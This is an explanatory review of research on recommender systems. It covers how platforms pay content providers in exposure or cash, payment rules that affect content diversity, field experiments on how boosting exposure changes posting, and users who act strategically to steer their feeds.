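Attention is scarce for a platform even without many new videos, because viewers could always watch advertisements instead. Platforms also use attention to compensate providers. Chen and colleagues treat exposure as the wage that an advertising-funded platform pays, and work out which providers should receive it, which viewers should supply it and when the platform does better to pay cash.

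### Attention as a wage

In this model, each provider works in one category, such as football. A video's quality is the provider's ability multiplied by its effort, and providers work only as hard as their exposure makes worthwhile. Each viewer likes one category and learns a video's value only by watching it. Viewers stay as long as the feed as a whole, including advertisements, is worth the attention it takes.

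Suppose there are 100 football fans and 100 chess fans, and each viewer gives up something worth 1 to watch an item. The value football fans place on a unit of quality is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, and they get nothing from chess. An audience of X viewers is worth √X/10 to a provider, so a provider will put in one unit of effort for 100 viewers and 1.41 units for 200.

For now, we assume that the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes. It can then require as much effort as each provider is willing to make for the exposure they get, and show each viewer advertisements until the feed is only just worth watching. The platform can add one advertisement for each unit of value that videos create beyond the amount needed to make them worth a viewer's attention. The table shows this surplus for football providers of different ability, depending on who sees their video.

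| Provider's ability | All 100 football fans | Plus 44 chess fans | Plus all 100 chess fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | −36 | −73 |
| 1.1 | 10 | −12 | −44 |
| 2.4 | 140 | 144 | 139 |
| 3.0 | 200 | 216 | 224 |

### Why viewers see videos they would rather skip

When all 100 football fans watch, the provider with ability 1.1 makes a video of quality 1.1. The 27 least keen fans get less than 1 from it and would rather skip it. If the platform did not show it to them, the provider would make less effort because it would have only 73 viewers. Quality would fall to 0.94, and the surplus from those 73 fans would drop slightly below zero. The platform therefore shows the video either to all the football fans or to nobody.

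Chen and colleagues call the unwanted viewing an attention subsidy. It leads providers to make better videos, whereas the subsidies in the matching model of Mladenov and colleagues kept providers from leaving.

The same feedback between audience and effort explains why exposure jumps from zero as ability rises. A provider with a single viewer would put in a tenth of a unit of effort, and the result would not be worth that viewer's time. In the example, it is best to show the provider to nobody when ability is just below 1 and to all 100 football fans when it is just above. Chen and colleagues prove that there is always such an "attention cliff", though if users have different tastes from those in the example, the first audience may be only part of the category.

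Chess fans get nothing from football videos, but showing them the videos can make the videos better. For the provider with ability 2.4, 44 chess viewers raise effort from 1 to 1.2 and quality from 2.4 to 2.88. Football fans gain 48 from this, and chess fans lose 44. For the provider with ability 1.1, the same 44 viewers would add only 22 for football fans. The platform therefore starts showing a football provider's video to chess fans when the provider's ability passes 2, and shows it to all of them when ability passes 2.83. Chess fans benefit in turn when football fans have to watch the most able chess providers.

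These results can also hold when viewers get some value from other categories. In a numerical example of this case, the platform still recommended videos that were not worth the viewer's attention. In another example, where each additional unit of attention burdened viewers more than the last, increasing the number of providers by half cut the share of ability levels that received any exposure from 50 to 37.5 percent.

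### What the platform cannot see

If the platform knows viewers' tastes, it chooses the same videos and audiences as a planner who cares only about viewers and removes all advertising. The choices differ when tastes are private, because a platform that cannot tell keen football fans from casual ones cannot show the keen ones more advertisements for the same videos. In the example, it can run only as many as the least keen fan will sit through. It therefore chooses videos as if every fan valued quality at 0.8, while the planner uses the true average of 1.

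Both of them have a problem when only providers know their own ability. An able provider can make a video as good as a less able one's with less effort, so if modest work earns exposure, the ablest are tempted to do modest work too. The table shows the ability a provider needs at each stage if abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 4.

| Audience | Everything known | Planner, private information | Platform, private information |
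|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Some viewers from the other category | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Everyone | 2.83 | 3.41 | 3.77 |

In this example, hidden ability excludes far more providers than advertising does. It also leads providers of different abilities to post videos of the same quality. On the advertising-funded platform, every provider with an ability between 2.63 and 3.25 gets 100 viewers and posts a video of quality 2.63. A provider with ability 3.2 needs 18 percent less effort to make a video of that quality than one with ability 2.63.

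Chen and colleagues prove that, if each additional unit of exposure is worth less to providers than the last, the planner gives every provider at least as much exposure as the platform does. Average quality is also at least as high under the planner. In the example, it is 1.20 under the planner and 1.08 under the platform, counting providers who post nothing as 0. Individual providers can still produce higher quality under the platform. One with ability 2.7 posts a video of quality 2.63 under the platform and 2.5 under the planner, who requires less quality for the same audience.

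The platform's inability to see tastes harms small categories most. Suppose a hobby has eight fans, with the same range of tastes as the football fans. For so few people, even the ablest provider would make a video of quality 1.13. The average fan would get 1.13 from it at a cost of 1, so the planner would keep the hobby. The least keen fan would get only 0.9, so the platform would drop it. This decision would be the same if the platform could see providers' ability, because a category's survival depends on its best provider, and there is no abler provider who could pretend to be that one.

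The planner measures welfare as viewers' value minus their attention costs, which excludes providers' gains. The comparison also leaves out who would pay for a platform without advertising.

### When cash becomes cheaper than exposure

A platform can pay providers with money as well as exposure. Showing a football video to one more chess fan costs the platform the revenue from one advertisement. The platform should pay in exposure as long as an extra viewer is worth more to the provider than that lost revenue, and pay in money after that point.

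Suppose a football provider earns 1 cent in sponsorship from its 100th viewer, half a cent from its 150th and nothing from its 200th, with the amount falling steadily in between. The platform has to give this provider a reward worth 200 cents to get the quality it wants. The 100 football fans supply 150 cents of that. The table shows what the remaining 50 cents cost the platform.

| Extra reward | Advertisement earns 0.5 cents per view | Advertisement earns 0.8 cents per view |
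|---|---|---|
| All in exposure (100 chess fans) | 50 | 80 |
| All in cash | 50 | 50 |
| Cheapest mix | 37.5 (50 chess fans, 12.5 cents) | 48 (20 chess fans, 32 cents) |

When advertisements earn more, 30 fewer chess fans have to watch football. Chen and colleagues therefore predict that platforms with more profitable advertising will make more relevant recommendations. Conversely, a law that made targeted advertising less profitable could lead a platform to pay providers more in exposure and less in cash, and so to recommend more videos that viewers do not want. This prediction is theoretical and applies to a platform with no competitors, and the paper does not test it.

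If each extra viewer is worth less to a provider than the last, as here, the platform pays cash only to providers above some level of ability and gives the rest exposure alone. Providers above that level all get the same exposure, plus cash that rises with ability. The pattern can be less regular if, for example, sponsors are interested only in providers with a large enough audience. The platform may then pay cash up to a point and switch back to exposure once that can take the provider's audience past the sponsors' minimum.

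### Paying for engagement or for views

Real platforms mostly pay all providers by the same formula. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares two common formulas, payment for exposure and payment for engagement. In its model, the platform shows each user the K items that match best. The user picks one, partly for reasons the platform cannot predict, such as mood.

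Suppose 60 casual users each get a utility of 0.1 from a general video, and 20 enthusiasts each get 1 from a specialist one. Neither group watches the other kind. One provider makes a general video, and a second can make either kind.

| Second provider's choice | Paid per view | Paid for engagement | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| General video | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Specialist video | 20 | 20 | 26 |

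Payment per view leads the second provider to make another general video, and payment for engagement leads it to serve the enthusiasts. If a general video were worth only 0.01, the total would be 0.6 under payment per view and 20.6 under payment for engagement. Yao and colleagues prove that when users see only one recommendation, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large under payment per view, while under payment for engagement it is always below 2.

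The guarantee for engagement improves slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of recommendations each user gets. If the unpredictable part of a user's choice has a standard deviation of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, the price of anarchy is at most 1.84 with five recommendations and still as much as 1.54 with a hundred. It stayed below the limit in simulations, where the worst of ten games with five providers had a price of anarchy of 1.72 with one recommendation and 1.42 with five. The guarantee also covers providers who learn by trial and error and never settle into an equilibrium, as long as they do at least as well in the long run as they would have with any single fixed choice.

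This result is more favourable to showing users the best match than the results of most earlier models, in which providers could leave or competed only for exposure. Here the platform pays providers exactly what users get from their items, so engagement and user welfare are the same by assumption. Production costs do not count. The result therefore does not justify paying for clicks or watch time that providers can raise with clickbait.

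### Paying less for a crowded subject

Even when a platform pays providers for the true value users get, too many providers can choose the same subject. Suppose there are ten providers and 20 users, each of whom gets one recommendation. Eleven of the users are football fans, and the other nine each like a different subject. If the platform pays 1 for each satisfied user and splits the payment among providers of equally good videos, ten football providers get 1.1 each. A provider who switched to another subject would get 1, so all ten make football videos and only the 11 football fans are satisfied. All 20 users would be satisfied if one provider made football videos and the other nine each covered one of the other subjects.

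*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team, traces this loss to a property called monotonicity. A payment rule is monotone if the total paid to all providers never falls when one provider's item becomes a better match. The paper also sets some basic requirements of merit, such as that a better match never earns less than a worse one. Payment for exposure and payment for engagement both meet all these conditions. In games like the example, every rule that meets them leads every provider to the largest group. With many providers, welfare is then at most about K/(K + 1) of what is possible.

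Yao and colleagues drop monotonicity but keep the merit requirements. Under their "backward" rules, a provider's pay depends on its own score and the scores of the providers ranked below it. Suppose a user gives full attention to the first recommendation, half as much to the second and none to the third. The best backward rule for this user gives the following payments.

| Provider | Score | Payment | Payment if C's score rises to 0.7 |
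|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.35 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each payment is what the user would lose if that provider's item disappeared. Without A, for instance, the user's total would fall from 1.3 to 0.95. When C improves, A and B become easier to replace, so the total payment drops from 0.60 to 0.20. No provider loses money by improving its own score.

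In the football example, the best backward rule pays nothing to providers whose videos are equally good substitutes. Any of the ten football providers can therefore gain 1 by moving to a subject that nobody covers. They stop moving when each subject has one provider, and all 20 users then get what they want.

The Shapley mediator is also a backward rule, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in place of the user's attention. Every backward rule gives the game an exact potential, so the providers can reach an arrangement where none gains by changing strategy alone. When the weights are the user's attention, this potential equals welfare, so any change that benefits the provider making it also raises welfare. Providers can still stop at an arrangement where no single change would raise welfare, even though a better arrangement exists.

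Yao and colleagues tested the rules on ten simulated providers who all began by serving the largest of eight groups of users. The backward rules produced more welfare than payment for exposure or engagement. Most of the gain went to the smaller groups, and the largest group lost little or nothing. The advantage shrank when it was harder for providers to leave the content they knew best.

Welfare in this model is users' value minus production costs. Payments cancel out because they only move money from the platform to providers, so the measure excludes how much a rule costs the platform. Yao and colleagues leave limited budgets to later work. Providers would also bear more risk. In the football example, the only football provider earns 11 but would earn nothing if a rival posted an equally good video. The model does not let providers leave, but a real provider might not survive that loss of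 income.

### When pay depends on estimated tastes

All these formulas use scores that the platform calculates from its estimates of users' tastes. These estimates can have bias, which is a consistent error in one direction, or variance, which is scatter caused by noisy data. Suppose a user's taste for niche content is 0.6 and the platform estimates it from one rating. Without regularisation, the estimate is right on average but typically off by 0.2. Regularisation with a penalty of 1 halves the scatter to 0.1, but it also halves the average estimate to 0.3.

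Bias does more harm when providers compete, because they then make items to match the estimate. For a user who prefers popular content, Wang and colleagues find that the penalty needed with a fixed catalogue grows in proportion to the number of items when ratings are noisy enough to matter. With competing providers, the largest penalty worth using grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number. On a large enough platform, competition therefore favours lower bias, even though the estimates are noisier.

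How the platform rewards providers made little difference to this result. In simulations based on MovieLens, the best penalty was 0.8 with a fixed catalogue and between 0.2 and 0.4 with competing providers, whether they earned exposure, engagement, their own match score or a backward payment. In 32 further comparisons, competition lowered the best penalty in 30 and left it unchanged in two.

Wang and colleagues measure welfare as the total value users get according to their true tastes, and leave out production costs. Boutilier and colleagues object to using such totals as a platform's goal, because these don't account for what providers spend and gain, or how evenly users share the benefit.

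### How platforms pay in practice

TikTok's Creator Rewards and YouTube's Partner Program pay providers money on top of exposure, and Chen and colleagues note that much of the money from such programmes goes to leading influencers. This fits their prediction that cash goes to the most capable providers. But any programme that pays in proportion to views or watch time would concentrate money in the same way. Such programmes also tie money to exposure, whereas the platform in the model raises cash payments while holding exposure fixed.

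Yao and colleagues report that platforms more often reward established providers for engagement and new ones for exposure. In their model, rewarding exposure is riskier, but a platform has little engagement history for judging a newcomer.

Sponsors limit what any of these formulas can do, since American providers are expected to earn more from sponsors than from platforms. Suppose that, in the game with 11 football fans, the platform has used a backward rule to get every subject covered, and sponsors pay providers a fixed amount per viewer. The chess provider has one viewer. If it switched to football, it would lose its platform payment but get an average of 5.5 viewers by sharing the football audience. To keep it on chess, the platform would have to pay it more than 4.5 times what sponsors pay per viewer.

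## Field experiments on how exposure changes what providers post

Models of exposure and payment assume that providers respond to rewards, but they cannot show how strongly. A platform's ordinary records are also a poor guide, because attention is not distributed at random (Huang and Narayanan, 2020, *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*). Providers who get many likes may post more because they are keener or more skilled, not because of the likes. A platform can avoid this problem by giving more exposure to randomly chosen providers and comparing what they post with what everyone else posts.

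### A small average at Facebook

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook chose 2 percent of providers at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2 percent, these providers got 26 percent more likes and 9 percent more comments, and they posted 0.19 percent more.

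Such a small average increase could mean that every provider posted slightly more, or that one in a hundred posted 19 percent more and the rest posted as much as before. In the second case, a platform could get almost all the extra posts by boosting only the few who respond.

To find them, Lada and colleagues trained three models. They trained the first on the boosted group to predict how much a provider posts, given audience size, past activity and other traits. They trained the second on the unboosted group to predict the same thing. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much a boost would change a particular provider's posting. The third model predicted that difference, so that Facebook could score providers who were not in the experiment.

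They then split providers into two groups by the most important trait in the third model. A boost raised posting by 1.5 percent (give or take 1.1 points) in one group and by 0.11 percent (give or take 0.17 points) in the other, so the second group may not have responded at all. If these two groups included every provider, an overall average increase of 0.19 percent would mean that the more responsive group wrote only about 6 percent of the posts.

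A simple example shows why users might gain from such targeting. Two viewers each see one item a week. Provider A's item is worth 1 to each viewer, but A will post nothing next week regardless of the response. Provider B's item is worth 0.8 to each, and B will post another like it next week only if somebody responds to this one. The myopic policy shows A's item to both viewers, who get a total of 2 this week and nothing new next week. If one viewer sees B's item instead and responds, the total this week is 1.8, and next week both viewers get 0.8. With next week's value discounted by 10 percent, the two-week total is 3.24. Showing B's item is an attention subsidy, like those in the model of Chen and colleagues.

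Facebook built the scores into its ranking. In principle, this gives providers a reason to act as if they are easily discouraged, but a single provider could gain little by doing so because the score depends on traits such as audience size. The experiment counted extra posts but did not measure how much users valued them.

### The first few responses

LinkedIn had already tried something similar. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn's feed ranked each post partly by its value to the viewer and partly by its value to the provider. The value to the provider was the chance that the viewer would respond, multiplied by how much a response would encourage the provider to post again.

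The first version used a rule of thumb for encouragement, e^(−r), where r is the number of responses the provider could already expect. This equals 1 for someone who expects no responses, 0.37 for one response and less than 0.01 for five. A later version estimated encouragement from a month of data on active members by predicting who would post in the following week. Members who visited about once a month were more sensitive to feedback than those who visited daily. These estimates are correlational, so they could partly reflect other differences between members.

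The rule of thumb raised the number of providers who kept posting from week to week by 5.26 percent, without reducing viewers' activity. The later version added another 3.5 percent, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five. Tu and colleagues tracked many other measures, and several of the gains they report only just passed the usual test for statistical significance, so a few may be due to chance.

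LinkedIn's 5.26 percent and Facebook's 0.19 percent can't be compared directly, because LinkedIn counted people who kept posting and Facebook counted posts. LinkedIn also gave extra exposure to people who expected few responses, while Facebook boosted providers at random, including many who already had an audience.

### Boosting small providers

On one large Asian short-video platform, about 99 percent of providers have fewer than a thousand followers. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analyse an experiment that the platform ran on 960,401 of these small providers from 18 March to 1 April 2022. The platform ranked the videos of a random half higher, which gave them 266 percent more exposure than the other half. The promoted providers posted 5.87 percent more videos and gained nearly four times as many new followers as the rest.

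Viewers liked and commented on the boosted providers' videos at about the same rate as before, so the extra output did not seem to lower quality. That comparison covers only the one in five providers who posted during the experiment, and likes are an imperfect measure of quality.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the boost worked best for small providers who were already fairly popular. These providers added more videos than the others, but they also posted more than ten times as much to begin with. By the paper's figures, their output rose by about 3 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the rest, so the less popular providers changed their habits more. A platform that wants the most extra videos per boosted provider would still do better to boost the popular ones.

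Viewers tend to watch for less time when they are shown more videos by small providers. In December 2022, the same platform removed half of small providers' videos from the pool of possible recommendations for 4.5 million viewers. Over eleven days, these viewers watched 0.33 percent longer than 9 million others. The most active viewers, who make up under 2 percent of the audience but 42 percent of watch time, showed no such increase. Hu and colleagues report that they watched less, and suggest that they value variety, but the estimated fall of about 0.1 percent is within the margin of error.

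### What providers see in their own feeds

Most people who post videos also watch them, so a recommender can affect what they make without changing how widely it shows their own videos. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, with an experiment on a video-sharing platform from 8 to 15 January 2021. For a random tenth of users, the platform stopped recommending some of its most-followed providers, fewer than one in 2,000 of all providers. Another tenth kept the usual feed.

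The researchers analysed 100,000 users who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. The altered feed showed providers with about a quarter fewer followers on average. Users with this feed spent 1.34 percent less time watching and uploaded 2.71 percent more videos. Recommending popular providers therefore increased viewing but reduced uploads.

Exposure cannot explain the rise in uploads, because the altered group's follower counts did not change, and neither did the likes, comments and shares their videos received. Zeng and colleagues offer two other explanations, which the experiment could not separate. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see providers who are less famous may think they have a better chance themselves.

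The video app Kuaishou has since tried to choose videos that prompt viewers to make their own. *ALM-MTA* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how much seeing a particular video raised a person's chance of uploading one. When Kuaishou used these estimates in its ranking, the number of people posting each day rose by 0.6 percent and time spent on the app hardly changed. The number of providers who followed trends rose by a similar 0.56 percent, so some of the new supply was probably imitation. The estimates are also rough, since by the company's own criterion about 22 percent of the links the model drew between a video and a later upload were correct, up from 4 percent under the previous method.

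### Very small payments

A platform can also offer cash. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment run from 23 to 29 August 2021 on a global short-video platform. The experiment covered people who had posted on fewer than three days in the previous four weeks, and the analysis uses 7.3 million of them. Four randomly assigned groups could earn a single reward, worth between about 2 and 7 US cents, for posting at least one video that week. A fifth group got no offer.

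The paper reports how much each reward raised the share of people who posted. The last column shows what the platform paid per extra person who posted, compared with the reward in the row above, assuming everyone who posted collected the money.

| Reward | Increase in people posting | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cents | 13.0% | 15 cents |
| 3.6 cents | 16.2% | 67 cents |
| 5.4 cents | 18.3% | $1.05 |
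| 7.2 cents | 19.7% | $1.60 |

The extra cost rises steeply because a higher reward also goes to everyone who would have posted for less. The response was weaker among people who had posted least in the past month and stronger among those who had watched least.

Zhang and colleagues used the data to build a model that picks a reward for each person, which can be an amount the platform never tried. When they withheld the data on one of the four rewards, the model predicted that reward's effect with an average error of 2.25 percent.

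These experiments don't establish that two cents does more than tripling someone's exposure, because they differ in other ways. The reward came with an explicit request to post a video, while providers whose videos were boosted received no message. Some people may also have uploaded any video already on their phones to collect the money, and the study measured whether they posted, not whether viewers enjoyed the videos.

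Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to be paid per click or per article. Those paid per click published 74 percent fewer articles but drew 107 percent more page views a day. They earned less overall, while the outlet's profits rose. They also moved from local news towards attention-grabbing politics, so readers who relied on the outlet for local news may have been worse off even though its total audience grew.

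### Why competition misleads a test

A boosted provider's extra views have to come from other providers. Suppose 100 providers share 1,000 views a day, and each posts one video for every 10 views it gets. The platform boosts half of them, giving each twice as many views as an unboosted provider.

| Providers boosted | Views for each boosted provider | Views for each unboosted provider | Videos posted by all 100 |
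|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 100 |
| Half | 13.3 | 6.7 | 100 |
| All | 10 | – | 100 |

In the test, boosted providers post twice as much as the comparison group. Boosting everyone would not change how much providers post, because part of the difference comes from discouraging the comparison group and the rest comes from extra views that the platform could not give to everyone.

Facebook avoided most of the first problem by boosting only 2 percent of providers, so nearly all the extra views came from people outside the comparison. Its result is a fair estimate of how a provider responds to more exposure. It does not show how much total posting would rise if the company moved exposure from one kind of provider to another, because that also depends on how much the providers who lose exposure cut back.

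Hron and colleagues argue that tests that split viewers between algorithms miss how providers respond to a new algorithm. Zeng and colleagues studied a platform that hid its most popular providers from only a tenth of users, so those providers kept most of their audience. They might have stopped posting if the platform had hidden them from everyone.

The tests of rewards, altered feeds and boosted videos also lasted only seven to fifteen days. Providers can post more often in that time, but they can rarely master a new subject, hire an editor or decide to stop posting.

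LinkedIn reduced the competition problem by choosing a sample of members, changing the feeds of their connections, and measuring only how the chosen members behaved. Each chosen member's potential audience therefore mostly saw one version of the feed. But each observation requires a whole network of people, which left Tu and colleagues with a small sample. This is probably why they could not tell whether their later version's 3.5 percent gain was real. The networks also overlapped, which tends to make effects look smaller than they are.

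### What it costs to separate the groups

The most thorough solution is a two-sided design, which splits both viewers and providers into two groups and shows each group of viewers only a different group of providers. Boosted and unboosted providers then never compete for the same viewer.

In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap (2026) show that separating viewers and providers into groups changes the platform the experiment is meant to measure. They gave every group on a large short-video platform the same algorithm, so any difference had to come from the experimental design. Some viewers could see new and little-known posts from 70 percent of providers, and an equally large group could see them from only 10 percent. The second group spent 12 percent less time on such posts and finished 19 percent fewer of them. In a smaller cell, with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent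 of providers, viewing time was 30 percent lower. Time spent on established content rose slightly, so the effect on the whole feed was much smaller, but most experiments on providers concern new posts.

One might expect the problem to vanish on a big enough platform, where even a tenth of the catalogue is huge. It depends on how rare the best matches are. If a viewer's satisfaction with different items is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 1,000 items is worth 0.999 on average and the best of 100 is worth 0.990, so losing nine-tenths of the catalogue hardly matters. Satisfaction may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that a few items are far better than the rest and a larger catalogue keeps turning up better ones. In that case, Shen and colleagues prove that a viewer who keeps a share p of a large catalogue loses a fraction of about

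1 − p^(1/α),

where a higher α means that exceptional items are rarer. The size of the catalogue does not appear in the formula.

Their figures for finished posts imply an α of about 9.2. A group with a tenth of the providers would then finish 22 percent fewer new posts than it would with the full catalogue. To keep the loss below 5 percent, each group would need 62 percent of the providers, which is impossible with two separate groups. For viewing time, each would need 47 percent, so the platform could run only one such experiment at a time.

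The data cannot establish that the tail is heavy, and the formula predicted a loss of only 21 percent of viewing time in the smallest cell, when the actual loss was 30 percent. The loss largely cancels out when an experiment compares two equally isolated groups, but the result still comes from a platform with worse recommendations than the real one. If isolating the groups would do too much damage, Shen and colleagues suggest alternatives such as switching the whole platform back and forth between two algorithms. Switching keeps the catalogue intact but works only if conditions stay steady over time.

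### How strongly posting responds

The small cells in the isolation experiment reduced providers' potential audiences as well as viewers' choices, and the providers posted less. Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in output for each 1 percent change in a reward. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, set out to estimate the elasticity of posting with respect to likes and comments, using two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, where most people post without pay.

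To make the field experiments easier to compare, the last column of the table shows what each result would imply if attention doubled and the elasticity stayed constant.

| Experiment | Change in attention | Change in posting | Implied effect of doubling attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 26% more likes | +0.19% | +0.6% |
| Small providers boosted | 266% more exposure | +5.87% | +3.1% |
| Isolation, 10% cell | 32% less viewing time on new posts | −2.4% | +4.4% |
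| Isolation, 2% cell | 46% less viewing time on new posts | −3.6% | +4.2% |

These measures of attention differ, and the effect on posting probably weakens as attention grows. Still, the effects are all small and in the same direction. Doubling the attention a provider receives seems to raise posting by at most a few percent in the short run.

### Accuracy against volume

Providers may post less even when the total amount of attention stays the same, if an extra video wins them little of it. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* studies this with a model based on Antoine Cournot's 1838 theory of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Each provider has a fixed subject and quality, and decides only how many items to post. A provider who posts x items that suit a user to degree w gets a share of that user's attention equal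 to

x × exp(βw) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all providers.

The number β is the inverse of the softmax temperature, so a higher β means more accurate recommendations. A provider's payoff is the total attention it receives minus its production costs.

Suppose provider A's videos are worth 0.9 to every user and provider B's are worth 0.5. The two share 1,000 views a week, and each video costs as much to make as 10 views are worth. In equilibrium, A and B post equally often.

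| β | A's share of views | Average value to users | Videos posted per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 39 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.85 | 21 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.89 | 3.5 |

When β is 0, views depend only on the number of videos, so each provider tries to outproduce the other. When β is 10, A gets nearly all the views and B almost none, regardless of how much either posts, so neither has much reason to make another video.

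The paper proves that the game always has exactly one pure equilibrium. If all users have the same tastes, more accuracy always raises their average satisfaction, and beyond some point it always lowers the total number of items. Below that point, the total can rise. For example, if provider A's videos cost twice as much to make as provider B's, B produces more than A under random recommendations. Making recommendations slightly more accurate brings the two closer to even competition, and the total grows by up to an eighth. In simulations with 200 providers and 1,000 users of varied tastes, satisfaction again rose with accuracy and the number of items fell. Some of these simulations were based on MovieLens ratings.

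A lower volume is not necessarily a loss. In the example, the 50 videos made under random recommendations cost half of what the providers earn, and users like them less on average than the few made when β is 10. The model's measure of satisfaction ignores the number of videos, so the paper adds a separate term for volume, with a weight the platform must choose. With a weight of one half, the best policy scored over 20 percent higher than a policy with near-perfect accuracy. It added most of its randomness for users with broad tastes, who lose least from an imperfect match.

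None of the field experiments varied accuracy. The one by Zeng and colleagues comes closest, since hiding popular providers reduced viewing and increased uploads, as one would expect from the model. But in the model, people post more because an extra item earns more attention, and the users in that experiment gained no attention. The paper, some of whose authors work at Meta, also reports that giving popular providers on Instagram more exposure often reduces engagement from less prominent ones, but it does not publish the figures.

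The boosted videos allow a rougher check on the size of the response. In the paper's simulations, a provider's cost rises with the number of items to the power 1.5, so the cost of one more item rises with the square root of that number. The boost gave small providers about 3.5 times as many views per video. With that cost function, a provider with a tiny share of all views should have posted about 12 times as much, but the actual increase was 5.87 percent. For the increase to be that small, cost would have to rise with roughly the 23rd power of the number of items.

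Some of these providers may not have noticed their extra views within two weeks, and many probably post for reasons other than attention. They might respond more if the boost lasted for years. But if providers are generally as slow to react as these were, a platform that made its recommendations less accurate would disappoint users at once and get few extra videos in return.

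## Users who act to steer their own feeds and other people's

Users can respond to an algorithm with their next click, much faster than providers can change what they make. Someone who enjoys a cat video may skip it for fear of seeing only cats afterwards. A recommender that treats clicks as a record of taste will then underestimate how much this person likes cats.

### Naive and strategic users

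A naive user responds to each item in the way that gives the most immediate value, while a strategic user chooses responses to maximize total value over the current recommendation and all later ones. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a viewer who will see ten more videos. The viewer expects that watching it will lead to a feed of cat videos, worth 0.3 each because the novelty soon wears off, and that skipping it will keep the feed mixed, worth 0.6 per video.

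| Response | Value now | Value of the next ten videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Skip | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The naive user watches the video, while the strategic user skips it. With only three more videos to come, the strategic user would watch too, since watching would give a total of 1.9 and skipping 1.8. A strategic user who believed that the platform counted only likes would watch the video without liking it, for a total of 7. The naive user watches in every case. So people are not naive if they behave differently when the only change is in what they believe about the algorithm or whether they expect further recommendations.

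### A music player that ignored its listeners

A platform cannot easily run this test on its own records, because changing the algorithm alters both what users see and what they believe. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) separated these effects with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions. The player had like, dislike and skip buttons, but it chose songs at random from 196 hits, so nothing a participant did could affect which songs it picked. The researchers analysed data from 657 participants after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results.

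At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the study would end with songs recommended for them personally. They told the other half that they wanted to learn what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone was supposed to use the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing about the algorithm.

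Participants who thought that likes counted rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, while those who thought that listening time counted rated 6.4. After adjusting for what people did in the first session, the likes group rated 2.9 more songs than the group given no information, and the listening-time group rated 3.0 fewer.

The promise of personal recommendations also changed behaviour, as the table shows.

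| Behaviour in the second session | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping within a song | +6.9 |

People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song. They seem to have gone through the songs quickly to give more feedback, even though this meant hearing less of the ones they enjoyed.

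The results for listening time were weaker. A strategic listener who believes that listening time counts should stay longer on good songs and leave bad ones sooner, so listening times should vary more. They varied more in the group that heard about listening time and less in the group that heard about likes, but neither difference was statistically significant after Cen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

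### Steering the algorithm or helping the researchers

Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which is called experimenter demand. Participants who are told that likes count may take this as a request for likes.

Cen and colleagues argue that a general wish to please cannot explain all their results. People who were promised recommendations clicked more, even though the promise did not mention any button and each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose. Those who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions did not mention likes. The promise also added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, a gap that a wish to please would not obviously produce.

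The evidence that people acted strategically is stronger for the promise of recommendations than for the descriptions of the algorithm. A hint about listening time could simply draw attention away from the buttons. If people adapt to an algorithm to get better recommendations, the descriptions should matter most to those who expect recommendations, but the experiment found no clear sign of this. Cen and colleagues suggest that people brought habits from real platforms, where likes do affect what comes next. That is plausible, but participants who were only trying to be helpful would have behaved in much the same way.

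The promise added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among the rest. This result does fit the strategic explanation, because regular listeners have more to gain from good recommendations.

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more like it. Others browsed in private mode or kept several YouTube accounts. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers, and it classed 47 percent as clearly strategic, 28 percent as non-strategic and the rest as neither. The 47 percent figure is rough, because repeated runs gave quite different shares, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question included examples of steering that may have prompted people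 to say yes.

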